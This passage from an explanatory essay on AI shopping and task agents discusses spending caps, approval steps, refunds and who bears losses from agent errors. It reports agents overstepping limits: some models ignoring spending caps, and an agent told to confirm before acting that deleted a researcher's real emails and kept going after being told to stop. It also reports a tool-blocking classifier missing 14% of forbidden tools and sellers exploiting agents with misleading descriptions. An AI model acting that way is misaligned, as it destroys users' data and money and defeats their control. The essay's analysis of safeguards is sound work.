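Spending caps usually prevent purchases above the limit. When Shimizu and colleagues priced an otherwise attractive item 20% above the user's stated limit, the sixteen models bought it only 0.4% of the time. Below the limit, price hardly mattered under the more permissive instructions, and the models bought 91% to 99% of the time whether the item cost 12% of the limit or 90%. If a user sets a generous cap to avoid missing something, her agent may treat it as a budget. Some models also ignore caps, as in the flight and bargaining studies, so a limit enforced by the payment system is safer than one written in a prompt.

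Approval steps need enforcement too. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting her real emails anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Software that sits between the agent and its tools can block such actions, but it has to identify what each tool does. Yan tested a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 5 with simulated "never" rules, and it missed 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked.

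Refunds are most useful for rare, expensive mistakes. Return shipping cost about $8 for the returnable items in Shimizu and colleagues' cases. Even with free shipping, a return takes Clara ten minutes, which she values at €2.50, so she has no reason to return something over a €0.40 loss. Refunds also can't restore lost time, such as an hour spent in a waiting room.

Someone also has to pay for the refund, and card details alone can't settle who should. Shimizu and colleagues distinguish an agent's technical authority to pay from the user's permission for a particular purchase. An agent can have the technical authority to make a payment that Clara would have refused. A recorded approval can also be misleading, even though it looks like better evidence of her wishes. In Yan's experiment, relying on recorded approvals would have attributed to the user nine in ten of the unrequested actions that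 went through under standing rules. If approval always shifted the loss to Clara, companies could protect themselves by asking about everything.

Making the developer bear the loss would give it a reason to fix errors that are too small for any user to notice. A loss of €120 a year for each of a million users adds up to €120 million a year, and the developer is in the best position to see the pattern. But developers can't control every seller, and a seller that wrote a misleading description to exploit an agent is more responsible for the loss. A developer that had to pay for every mistake might also make its agents ask too often, which would waste users' time.

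Rules about mistaken purchases would also not cover much of how people use these models today. Bilal and colleagues argue that consumer protection may not fully cover models that shape financial decisions without executing them, and that regulators should examine both influence and execution. If Clara takes her assistant's advice and books the overpriced room herself, she has no unauthorized payment to dispute.
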